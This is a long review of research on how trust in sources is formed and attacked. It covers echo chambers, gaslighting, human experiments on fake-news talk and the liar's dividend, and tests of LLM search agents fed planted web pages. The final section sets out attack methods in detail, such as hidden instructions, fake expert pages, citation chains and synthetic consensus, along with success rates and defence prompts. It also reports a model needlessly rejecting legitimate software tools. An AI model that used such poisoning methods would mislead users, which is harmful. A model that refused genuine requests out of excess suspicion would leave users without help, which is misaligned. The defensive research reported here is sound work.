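One practical test, drawn from part of Nguyen's answer, is to ask what would exempt a source from the accusation. A warning about industry funding rests on financial records that exist whether or not the scientist agrees with the warner, and it doesn't discredit unfunded scientists, who can still check the result. The Pizzagate forum recognized no such exemption. One of its members, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with an assault rifle, found no captive children and gave himself up to the police. The forum then decided that he was a paid actor, solely because he had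 contradicted the theory. A warning that passes this test can still be unfair, because a manipulator can publicize genuine conflicts of interest on one side and keep quiet about those on the other.

Disagreement can sometimes be a good reason for distrust. Nguyen distrusts anyone who supports sexual orientation conversion therapy on every social or moral topic, and regards such shortcuts as unavoidable because there are too many specialists for anyone to check. Begby goes further, saying that people need others to inform them and check their reasoning, and can only choose these peers by starting from what they already believe. Those who disagree with them on many issues come to look like "anti-peers", whose opposition is a reason for greater confidence in their own views. The result is an echo chamber, but Begby argues that it may be a person's best protection where political opponents are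 trying to deceive each other.

Nguyen thinks that echo chambers are probably the work of people seeking power. Begby shows how one could form without a manipulator or any irrational step. But Begby assumes that the first beliefs are justified, and an adversary would target those beliefs. If it can supply the beliefs an agent uses to choose its peers, the agent will then discredit outside sources itself.

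The two philosophers agree that members of an echo chamber can be blameless. Nguyen imagines a teenager raised in one, who works hard to investigate new sources but judges each by beliefs learned from family, so honest effort increases the error. To escape, the teenager would have to suspend all beliefs about whom to trust and then consider every source afresh. Derek Black, whose neo-Nazi father had groomed him to lead the movement, took years to do something like this after Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish fellow student, began inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Nguyen infers that an outsider has to win a member's trust before facts can help. One case can't establish that, and Nguyen admits that most members have no apparent reason to start over. Starting over is also risky, because the attack on Olsson's agents worked on an agent that gave every source the same initial trust.

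### Gaslighting

An adversary can attack people's trust in themselves in the same way. The term gaslighting comes from Patrick Hamilton's 1938 play *Gas Light*. In the 1944 film version, Gregory secretly searches the attic for the jewels of his wife Paula's aunt, whom he murdered. When he lights the gas lamps there, the lights dim in the rest of the house. Paula notices this and hears footsteps overhead, but Gregory tells her she is imagining things. He also hides objects so that she seems to have moved them and forgotten. She gradually loses confidence in her own mind.

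The philosopher Kate Abramson analyses gaslighting as manipulation in which the gaslighter wants to destroy the victim's standing to disagree. When he says "That's crazy", he is making a demand backed by a threat, such as the loss of the relationship, rather than offering testimony for her to accept. Spear (2019), in *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, accepts much of this but argues that the victim must also trust the gaslighter's view of the situation. A threat can make her comply, but it can't by itself make her believe that her mind is failing, because she would have no reason to doubt herself if she thought he was the one misjudging things.

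A small calculation supports Spear's point. Suppose Paula thinks there is a 5% chance that her memory is failing. Suppose also that she and Gregory contradict each other if her memory is failing or he is deceiving her, and otherwise agree. Her trust in both after a contradiction depends heavily on how far she trusted him before:

| Trust in Gregory before | Trust in her own memory after | Trust in Gregory after |
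|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Unless she trusted her husband almost completely, he could not make her stop trusting her memory by contradicting it once. He would need fabricated evidence, such as the missing objects.

A warning about someone's own mind can be correct, just as a warning about other people can. Spear gives the example of a close friend who says you have been misremembering things lately and may have Alzheimer's disease. It can be rational to believe the friend, and gaslighting often looks just like this to the victim. Spear's rule is that people should give up trust in themselves only because of evidence that their faculties are failing, and never to please someone or save a relationship. The rule protects Pat, a golfer in the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*, whose fiancé patronizes her and hints that he will withdraw his affection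 if she doesn't see things his way. It protects Paula less, because Gregory fabricates such evidence.

*Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence* (Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends an account of gaslighting that doesn't require any particular intention. On this account, the victim faces a dilemma. She can trust the gaslighter and doubt her own competence, or reject what he says and face the consequences for the relationship. Hill discusses the account using the case of a graduate student who left a field of philosophy after many small incidents and tried to explain their reasons for feeling ostracized to sceptical fellow students. Honest disagreement from friends can create much the same dilemma. Intention still matters to someone deciding whom to believe, because a friend who is merely mistaken will not plant evidence.

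### Why self-trust matters for every other source

An agent's trust in itself affects all its other reliability estimates, because it uses its own faculties to check them. Outcome-based learning requires it to see and remember what happened, and belief-based learning requires beliefs that it considers better than guesses.

Olsson's equations quantify this effect. Suppose an agent has no opinion about a claim, then observes that it is true, and then hears a source deny it. The agent's initial trust in the source is 0.67, as in the earlier examples. If the agent puts the reliability of its own observation at 0.95, its trust in the source falls to 0.52. At 0.66, trust falls only to 0.63. At 0.5, trust stays at 0.67, and no number of such contradictions will change it. An agent that considers its own observations no better than chance can't learn that any source is unreliable, including the one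 that persuaded it to think so. Gentzkow and colleagues' agents instead became overconfident in their own reasoning, but they could still revise their trust in others.

Spear reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. People who accept that their perception, memory and judgment are all seriously defective have no basis for endorsing any conclusion, including one about what would be good for them. Spear follows the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in holding that any proof that these faculties work would be circular, since it would have to use them. Self-trust is therefore a reasonable default that needs no prior argument, though evidence such as regularly inconsistent memories can defeat it.

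An outside witness can help someone who has lost part of this trust. In the film, Paula begins to recover when a detective sees the lights dim too. For this to help, she must still trust her senses enough to take in what he says, and she must not have learned to distrust detectives. Rietdijk, in an article on what she calls collective gaslighting, argues that some political rhetoric attacks both kinds of trust. Politicians discredit their critics, offer counternarratives and deny plain facts, which can leave people isolated, unsure of themselves and unable to tell which sources are reliable.

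## Experiments on how people come to trust or distrust sources

Psychologists and political scientists have tested versions of two assumptions about trust, mostly in short online surveys. The first, used in models of belief-based learning, is that people trust a source more when it says what they expect. The second, used in arguments about echo chambers, is that a speaker can persuade people not to trust a source.

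### Judging the claim and the speaker together

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read five or six scenarios in which a speaker makes a claim. In one scenario, a man called Michael is either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, depending on the version, and he either says that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough or recommends drinking plenty of fluids. Some participants rated each claim from 0 to 10 before and after learning who had made it, and others rated each speaker before and after learning what he had said.

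In the first round, 99 people rated claims and 131 rated speakers. Most came from mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers then repeated each experiment with 79 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

| Average change on the 0–10 scale | First round | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a claim made by a reliable speaker | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim made by an unreliable speaker | −0.72 | −1.73 |
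| Trust in a speaker who said something expected | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a speaker who said something unexpected | −1.12 | −0.20 |

All the figures in the table except the last are clearly different from zero, and they range from about 0.5 to about 1.6 standard deviations. The drop in trust after unexpected claims, which matters most for an attack on an honest source, did not clearly replicate.

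Participants could not check any of the claims. They also didn't consider the unexpected ones certainly false, since they initially rated them 3.0 on average in the first round and 4.3 in the repeat. They judged speakers by plausibility alone, as belief-based learning requires.

Belief also fell when an unreliable speaker endorsed a claim, so participants treated some speakers as anti-reliable, which Olsson's model allows but the Bovens–Hartmann model doesn't. But participants distrusted these speakers because of how the scenario described them. The experiments don't show people coming to treat a speaker as anti-reliable merely because the speaker contradicted them, as Olsson's agents did in the worked attack.

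A third experiment, with 416 people, tested whether trust carries over from one claim to the next. Participants first read Michael's claim about the cough remedy, then his claim that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the second claim, and the instructions never mentioned reliability. Participants found the second claim 0.64 points (0.38 standard deviations) less convincing if the first had been unexpected.

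A comparison group that read only the second claim rated it almost as high as those who had first read an expected claim, and 0.56 points higher than those who had first read an unexpected one. Neither difference was conclusive. If the pattern is real, an unexpected claim makes people believe the speaker's next claim less, while an expected claim barely helps. An honest source with surprising news would then be believed less on its next report too. The second claim was always close in subject to the first, for example a yacht race after a horse race, so the experiment gives little evidence about how far distrust spreads.

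People also seem not to fully trust an experimenter who tells them how accurate their information is. Noor and Yang report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95% of participants behaved as if they were not completely confident in what they had been told about how the signals arose. Even slight doubt counts toward that figure, so it shows that doubt is common but not that it is large. Noor and Yang also note that people may depart from the stated information because they haven't made the effort to understand it.

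In a second experiment, Saeed (2026) made a signal rarer without changing what it should have implied. Suppose a signal appears 60% of the time if a claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in the claim and fully trusts these figures should be 67% confident after seeing the signal. If the figures are 6% and 3%, the answer is still 67%, because only the ratio matters. Saeed reportedly found that making a signal rarer in this way changed people's average beliefs.

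Noor and Yang's model offers an explanation. If a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the stated figures are wrong and that the signal appears half the time whether or not the claim is true, then after the common signal, their belief in the claim is 65% and their trust in the stated figures falls from 90% to 89%. After the rare signal, their belief is 57% and their trust falls to 45%. A source that accurately reports rare events could lose trust in the same way.

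### Talk of fake news

Slander of the news media often takes the form of general complaints about fake news. In an experiment by Van Duyn and Collier, participants who first encountered such talk from politicians and other elites trusted the media less than other participants did, and identified real news less accurately. The evidence on trust is borderline, because the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, when Van Duyn and Collier reran the analysis with a method better suited to coarse rating scales.

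Lower trust in a source matters only if people then give its reports less weight. *When Do Sources Persuade* describes an experiment in which researchers tried to change how credible people found a source, then measured how much its opinion articles persuaded them. The researchers were surprised to find no effect on persuasion for the less partisan of the issues tested. Measuring trust with a questionnaire can therefore lead to overestimating what an attacker has achieved.

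### The liar's dividend

A politician can also attack a single damaging report by calling it fabricated. Chesney and Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of making this claim falsely. They were worried about deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI, because their existence makes it easier to deny a genuine video.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a true story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In four of the experiments, the politician then either said nothing or called the story false. One version of the false denial stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed political opponents. The researchers wrote these replies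 and told the participants so afterwards.

Among participants who read the story as text, the denial that cited uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the denial that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who saw a denial. Blaming opponents raised support in both parties, by 0.28 standard deviations among people who shared the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

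Denials mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found an effect, a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from blaming opponents in November 2022. That effect may reflect growing awareness of deepfakes, since the share of participants who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% in early 2021 to 8%, or stronger party loyalty, since the experiment took place just after an election. The comparison between text and video is also imperfect, because the politician had to allege that somebody had deepfaked the video but only had to say that the text story was untrue.

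The evidence that the denials changed what people believed is less certain. Three experiments found no significant effect when participants were asked whether "the story" was true, perhaps because they were unsure whether this meant the scandal or the politician's reply. In the last experiment, participants were asked whether the politician had really made the remark, and 44% believed it without a reply, compared with 35–36% after a denial. In another experiment by the same researchers, fact-checking eliminated the politician's gain.

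### Does the denial damage the news outlet?

Schiff and colleagues expected these denials to reduce trust in the media, but found no significant change compared with silence. Trust was already low, with only 23–33% of people who saw no reply trusting the media. In the remaining experiment, 2,996 people each read either a claim that the story was misinformation, a simple denial or an apology. Trust in the media was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the claim of misinformation than after the apology, and 0.09 lower after the simple denial. An apology confirms that the press got the story right, so these differences may have arisen entirely because the apology raised trust, with the denials having no effect.

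The design also made it hard to detect a loss of trust in any one outlet. The researchers cropped news banners from the videos and removed other signs of where the stories came from, so participants had no particular outlet to blame. They could only report their trust in "the media".

Even a reader who believed the denial would have reason to lower their estimate of the press's reliability only slightly. Suppose they remember the press being right in 80 out of 100 reports. By the formula for a track record, its reports have a weight of 1.35, and one more apparent failure lowers this to 1.30. Twenty such failures would halve it, to 0.68. A single denial might therefore have no visible effect on trust, even if a long series of them would seriously damage it.

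Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the videos in the American experiments had been too familiar for denials to work, since participants rated half of them as somewhat familiar. In a German study, they showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the video on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Each participant then read either an apology or a false statement that the video was a deepfake.

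Participants rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7 after the deepfake claim than after the apology. They also leaned about 0.9 points further towards thinking that someone had manipulated the video. Trust in the media was again unaffected.

The leadership result may overstate the liar's dividend, because there was no group in which the politician stayed silent. Apologizing for slurring at work admits a fault, and people may have marked down the politicians who did so. The researchers' analysis fits this reading, because increased doubt about the video accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.2 points. The effect on how people saw the video is more worrying. People who had read an apology for one of the two genuine videos rated it 4.1 on average, where 4 meant "undecided". The average was 5.2 among those who had read the deepfake claim.

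People who thought the video was fake tended to trust the media less, with a correlation of −0.20. Grohmann and colleagues can't tell from this which came first. Doubting a video might reduce trust in the press, or people who already distrust the press may be more likely to doubt a video.

In both sets of experiments, the politician spoke after the damaging report, so the experiments test the reply "he would say that" more than the advance warnings that philosophers have debated.

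### Distrusting everything and telling true from false

Attempts to protect people against misinformation, such as fact-checks and lessons in spotting fakes, also remind them that fakes exist, so they may similarly make people doubt true stories as well as false ones. Grohmann and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues (2022) and Van der Meer and colleagues (2023) as evidence that awareness of misinformation can make accurate information seem less credible.

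More doubt about true stories is not necessarily a failure, because doubt about false ones may increase by more. That would improve discrimination, meaning the ability to tell true stories from false ones. A general loss of trust lowers belief in both kinds equally and leaves discrimination where it was. The following figures are invented:

| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Correct judgments if half of stories are false | Correct judgments if 1 in 20 is false |
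|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 70% | 40% | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| General loss of trust | 55% | 25% | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Better discrimination | 70% | 25% | 72.5% | 70.3% |
| Some of both | 62% | 20% | 71.0% | 62.9% |

A researcher who measured only belief in false stories would count all three changes as successes. Measuring the gap between belief in true stories and belief in false ones exposes the general loss of trust, because there the gap stays at 30 points. The last row is harder to judge because the gap grows to 42 points, but the effect on mistakes depends on how many stories are false. People make fewer mistakes than before in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false stories, but more if only one story in 20 is false, because nearly everything they have learned to doubt is true.

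Whether training helps therefore depends partly on how much false news people actually encounter. An experiment that shows equal numbers of true and false stories can make a harmful intervention look useful. Van Duyn and Collier's participants became worse at recognizing real news, which could reflect a general loss of trust or a mixture like the one in the last row. These two explanations differ in how participants' judgments of fake news changed.

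A general loss of trust would also help an adversary promote an unreliable source. If an agent weights sources by the log odds of their reliability and lowers every reliability estimate by 0.1, the weight of a source at 0.9 falls by 0.81 and that of a source at 0.6 by only 0.41, which narrows the better source's advantage.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

An adversary can promote a false report by attaching a convincing explanation to it. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested this in *When AI Persuades* with 205 people from an American university and Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an answer and a short explanation that participants understood to come from an AI. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. The researchers had a language model write the explanations in styles that ranged from plain statements to citations, equations,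 flattery and sympathy. They then discarded the explanations that seemed least trustworthy, as a competent attacker would.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave their reason. In about 65% of cases, they said they had relied on the explanation.

| Ratings | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
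| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

The near-tie in the first row is the paper's main result, but it excludes participants who said they had used their own knowledge, and they were the most likely to notice an error. Across all ratings, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some extent, and they did so much better on easy questions.

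On the hardest questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more, by 0.20 points, and the same happened in medicine and business. Wrong answers gained the most trust when their explanations resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and either citations and statistics or equations. Flattery and sympathy usually earned less trust than a neutral tone. Citations worked best as a credibility cue for people who had few other ways to judge the answer.

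Participants with strong initial trust in AI distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, although Fan and colleagues describe them as among the most vulnerable. They rated wrong answers higher than others did, at 4.61, but they rated right answers at 5.78, and this gap of 1.17 points was the largest of any group by initial trust. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, look more vulnerable because they rated right answers only 0.14 points above wrong ones. People over 65 had a gap of 1.07 points, though there were few of them.

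In the same study, whether an answer was right or wrong changed the trust rating of the next one by only about 0.01 points. Average ratings fell from 4.9 to 4.5 over a session of about 45 minutes in which three-quarters of the answers were wrong. When the researchers asked about trust in AI in general before and after the session, most people gave the same response. About one in ten moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about as many moved the other way.

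The explanations therefore led participants to give false reports more weight than they deserved, but didn't noticeably increase their trust in the AI as a source. This may be because participants judged trust without an objective outcome to learn from, and someone who never discovers that 30 answers were wrong has little reason to trust their source less.

Fan and colleagues report that trust fell steeply, to about 2 after ten "detected" attacks in a row. But they counted an attack as detected whenever the participant gave a rating of 3 or below. Someone who gave ten such ratings in a row probably tended to give low ratings anyway, so the pattern doesn't show that detecting attacks lowered anyone's trust. The participants also had nothing to lose by trusting a wrong answer, unlike a doctor or an investor.

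### From one session to several months

*Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) reports online experiments that paid participants for accuracy. False stories still substantially affected participants' beliefs after being corrected, while false numbers had little or no effect. The experiments measured belief in claims rather than trust in sources, but a false belief that survives correction can keep distorting how someone rates other sources.

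How much this matters depends on the size of the residue. Under Olsson's equations, an agent whose belief in a true claim remains at 0.3 would recover after two true reports from an honest source that it initially trusts at 0.67, but an agent whose belief is at 0.1, as in the worked attack, would not. Measuring the residue in people would show whether they would recover, provided they update roughly as the equations describe.

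The experiments by Collins, Schiff, Grohmann, Fan and their colleagues all measured trust within a single survey or session, so they did not measure how quickly a change in trust fades. Suppose someone hears a source slandered once a week, and each time their trust in it falls by 0.05 standard deviations. If half of the accumulated loss fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.10. If only 5% fades, the total reaches 0.74 after half a year and eventually approaches 1. An experiment with one exposure would find the same 0.05 loss in both cases, and researchers would probably dismiss it as noise.

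Collins and colleagues came closest to observing the loop between trust and belief. An unexpected claim reduced trust in its source, which then reduced belief in the next claim. To complete the loop, that changed belief would have to alter trust in someone else. Each step would also have to be strong enough to keep the effect from dying out, which the experiment couldn't measure because it stopped after two claims.

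Short surveys also don't let people choose whom to listen to. Participants who distrusted Michael still had to read his next claim. In ordinary life they could avoid him and, like the bandit learners, never find out that they had been wrong about him. To test whether people do this, researchers would have to let them choose their own sources for months and vary how often they learn which reports were true.

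## Experiments on language models that weigh web sources

A language model that answers from search results usually has no record of how often a page or its author has been right, and it seldom gets feedback on whether its answer was correct. It therefore relies on credibility cues, as people did when they judged an AI's answers by the accompanying explanations.

Models also learn preferences among well-known sources during training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that these preferences sometimes completely override the content. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested seven models that read images of news pages. In some, an outlet's brand or web domain affected perceived credibility more than signs of good or bad sourcing in the article did, while author names and page format mostly had no clear effect. An adversary that can't publish under a well-known name has to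 make an unknown one look credible.

### Planted pages in search results

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how easily this can be done in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* Their test, SearchGEO, is named after generative engine optimization, the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them in answers. They gave 13 models the same 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, consumer technology and legal problems. One question was about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and the attacker wanted the model to recommend one that doesn't exist.

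The researchers stored real Google results and replaced the top result, or the top three, with pages they had written. They never put these pages online. The models could search again before answering, and searches on other subjects returned only real results. Each model also answered every question with unaltered results. No model recommended the attacker's product in those 572 runs, so the planted pages caused the recommendations in the other runs. A recommendation counted even if the model added a caveat, such as advice to see a doctor.

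The model kept no memory between runs, so a planted page could gain too much weight in one answer but couldn't affect how the model treated the same source in the next. These tests therefore measure misplaced weight within a single answer, but not whether a model forms a lasting false estimate of a source, which would require memory that persists between tasks.

| What the attacker falsified | Planted results | Average success | Range across models |
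|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text that gives the model an instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 0–2.3% |
| Hidden text that looks like evidence | 1 | 2.4% | 0–18.2% |
| The summary in the search results, but not the page | 1 | 1.2% | 0–4.5% |
| Authority: a page that poses as an expert source | 1 | 14.2% | 0–27.3% |
| Consensus: three different kinds of page that agree | 3 | 24.8% | 0–72.7% |
| Authority with a citation chain: an expert page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 3 | 37.2% | 0–75.0% |

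Hidden instructions almost never worked, probably because developers train models to ignore commands in web pages. That training protects less against false evidence. Hidden instructions worked on Gemini 3 Flash 2.3% of the time, but hidden text that resembled a research finding, put in the same places, worked 18.2% of the time.

The success of citation chains is surprising because a review and a forum post that both depend on one expert page add little evidence to it, whereas three pages that agree without citing each other might at least be independent. The chain still did as well as the consensus or better on 11 of the 13 models. Either the models treated citations as confirmation, or the expert page gave the chain extra authority. Testing the same three pages with and without their citations would separate these explanations. The lower figure for authority alone is also hard to compare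 with these results, because that attack planted only one page.

Overall attack success ranged from 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.8%. These figures include the three kinds of attack that rarely worked. The other three averaged 55% success on Gemini 3 Flash.

The resistant models seemed to resist the attacks in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged some pages as possibly part of a coordinated campaign and answered from the rest. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average and apparently relied more on knowledge from its training. That works against imaginary supplements, but it could also make a model slow to accept true news. Searching more was not enough by itself, since DeepSeek V4 Pro searched 4.9 times per question and the attacks still succeeded 9.1% of the time.

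Even unsuccessful attacks sometimes influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was at least 0.3 in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks. The rate for failed hidden-text attacks was under 3%, which may be little more than ordinary variation between runs. The models also overrated their own answers when they had recommended the attacker's product on a technology question, giving them an average credibility of 0.61, compared with 0.30 from an outside model.

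All these figures assume that the attacker's pages already appear in the search results. That assumption is plausible. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied nine AI search systems and traced between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages the systems cited to one paid promotion network.

### Defence prompts and the opposite error

Chen and colleagues added a defence prompt to three of the more vulnerable models. The prompt followed guidance from the security organization OWASP and instructed the models to check where pages came from, treat web content as potentially hostile and find two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The overall attack success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

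On Gemini 3 Flash, the prompt reduced the success rate of synthetic consensus from 73% to 55%, but citation chains still succeeded about two-thirds of the time. Asking for several independent sources is a weak defence when the attacker supplies three pages that look independent.

The software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. Chen and colleagues also ran the three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with nearly its default settings. Forged authority succeeded 59% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash, up from 27% without OpenClaw, but it succeeded less often on the other two models. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused the difference.

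A model can also score well by being too suspicious. In another test, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons, called skills, that would let OpenClaw handle tasks such as payroll or trading. With unaltered search results, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time. When three planted pages promoted a fictional skill, Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and gave the command to install it.

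Claude's excessive suspicion was mostly limited to OpenClaw tasks that required it to act on information. It made no false rejections in 11 clean tests on other software, and none when the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks to involve only reading. However, it still usually failed to give a useful answer in those four tasks.

The main SearchGEO test would not have detected this problem, because a model that recommended nothing would also have scored 0%. As in the experiments on people, a fair test has to measure belief in true claims as well as false ones. Chen and colleagues point out that false rejections can help an attacker where fabricated brands are common. Someone could fill a market with obvious fakes to make a suspicious model reject the genuine products too.

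### Newer agents and apparent corroboration

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, tested ten agents on 120 questions from shoppers. They mixed 770 planted pages for 154 brands into 72,039 real ones. The false claim about each brand stayed the same, but the pages either simply asserted it, worked it into a natural-looking guide or review, or backed it up with ratings, certifications and reports.

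This table gives the share of agents' answers that endorsed a fictional brand after the agent had seen a planted page about it, without and then with a prompt that warned of manipulation:

| | Bare claim | In a guide or review | With apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% → 17% | 39% → 20% | 52% → 33% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33% → 33% | 48% → 49% | 47% → 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% → 11% | 32% → 24% | 36% → 19% |
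| Average of all ten agents | 43% → 29% | 48% → 36% | 51% → 39% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse here than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in SearchGEO, but the two tests differ too much to show that the newer model is easier to manipulate. Bi and colleagues counted only runs where the agent saw the fictional brand, and they counted remarks as weak as "worth considering". A score of 0% therefore describes only how a model handles one set of attacks.

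Apparent corroboration raised the average only from 43% to 51%. One reason may be that the attacker planted about five pages per brand in every version, so several sources could seem to support even a bare claim.

The warning made agents look for independent evidence in about 17% of runs, up from 2%. Among the agents that received it, only 23 runs included both an initial acceptance of the brand and a later successful check, and in 17 of those the agent dropped the brand. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely led agents to correct themselves, but these figures suggest that successful checks were rare and usually did lead to a correction. The warning also led agents to make an average of 1.8 more searches or page visits per question, and made the answers of all ten slightly less useful.

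### Official names and repeated text

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, examined what models do when two named sources contradict each other. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between the two values. The researchers measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added the names of invented sources:

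preference = P(answer A with source names) − P(answer A without them).

Most of the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Since the sources were fictional, the models could only be using general cues.

When one social media user's table appeared twice and the government's table once, all 13 models favoured the social media user, reversing the ranking. The repetition shifted the models' preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users shifted it by 34 points, but naming both users above a single table shifted it by only 6. Most of the effect therefore came from repeating the text rather than from adding a second supporter.

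Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore retrained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to match a frozen copy of itself. The training minimized

0.2 · D(f₀(U), f(U)) + 0.8 · D(f₀(U), f(R)).

Here f₀ is the frozen copy, f is the model in training, U is a prompt with no repetition, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second makes it answer as if the repetition were not there.

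The training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. When a government table competed with one that had no source, the training and a prompt about credibility together reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 to 9.55 points. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points, which is 72.5% of its original level. When the competing table came from social media users, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

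This correction makes a model consistent, but not necessarily accurate. Its target is the model's original assessment of a source, so a mistaken preference survives. Schuster and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would work in such a simple setting.

### When repetition should count, and when it does

Repeating a report adds nothing if it is only a copy. Two reports from one source can still be partly independent, for instance if separate reporters each make their own mistakes in passing on the same information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the correct weights for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a reliability of 0.65. The unit is the weight of one independent report:

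| Correlation between the reports' accuracy | 2nd report adds | 3rd report adds | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues' results seem to contradict those of Schuster and colleagues. When Chen's team planted one, two or three copies of the same expert page, the attack's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash stayed about the same. When they planted different pages that agreed, the success rate rose from 39% with one page to 55% with two and 77% with three.

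Several differences in design could explain this. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning, and measured small changes in probability. Repeating a table there meant that two tables supported one answer and only one supported the other. In SearchGEO, the copies competed with at least seven real results, and a change counted only if it altered the recommendation. With 44 questions per condition, the experiment could easily miss an effect of ten points. Chen and colleagues also tested repetition on only one model, and used copies and agreeing pages in different kinds of attack.

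Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, varied these features separately. They showed four models false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. This table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
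| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three wordings from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are reprints | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three wordings from three outlets, with a note that they are rewrites | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

The effect of repetition depends on both the model and the task. Copies from one outlet had a large effect on phi4 but none on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which responded to different wording instead. Repetition swayed Llama 3.2 3B, among other models, in Schuster and colleagues' forced-choice task, but here three copies from one outlet made it no more likely to accept the claim than a single report did. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither holds for language models in general.

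No model could reliably tell whether reports were independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note about reprints perfectly, but web pages rarely come with such a note. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found a similar pattern when each report's origin was spelled out. Repeating a report changed the choices of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by 2 percentage points. Adding a second speaker changed them by 6 points when the speaker had the same evidence and by 59 points when the speaker had separate evidence.

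A system can also remove copies before they reach the model. In tests by Metales and colleagues, a standard detector of similar text recognized 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a check for whether a later report mentions people, places or organizations that the earlier one doesn't.

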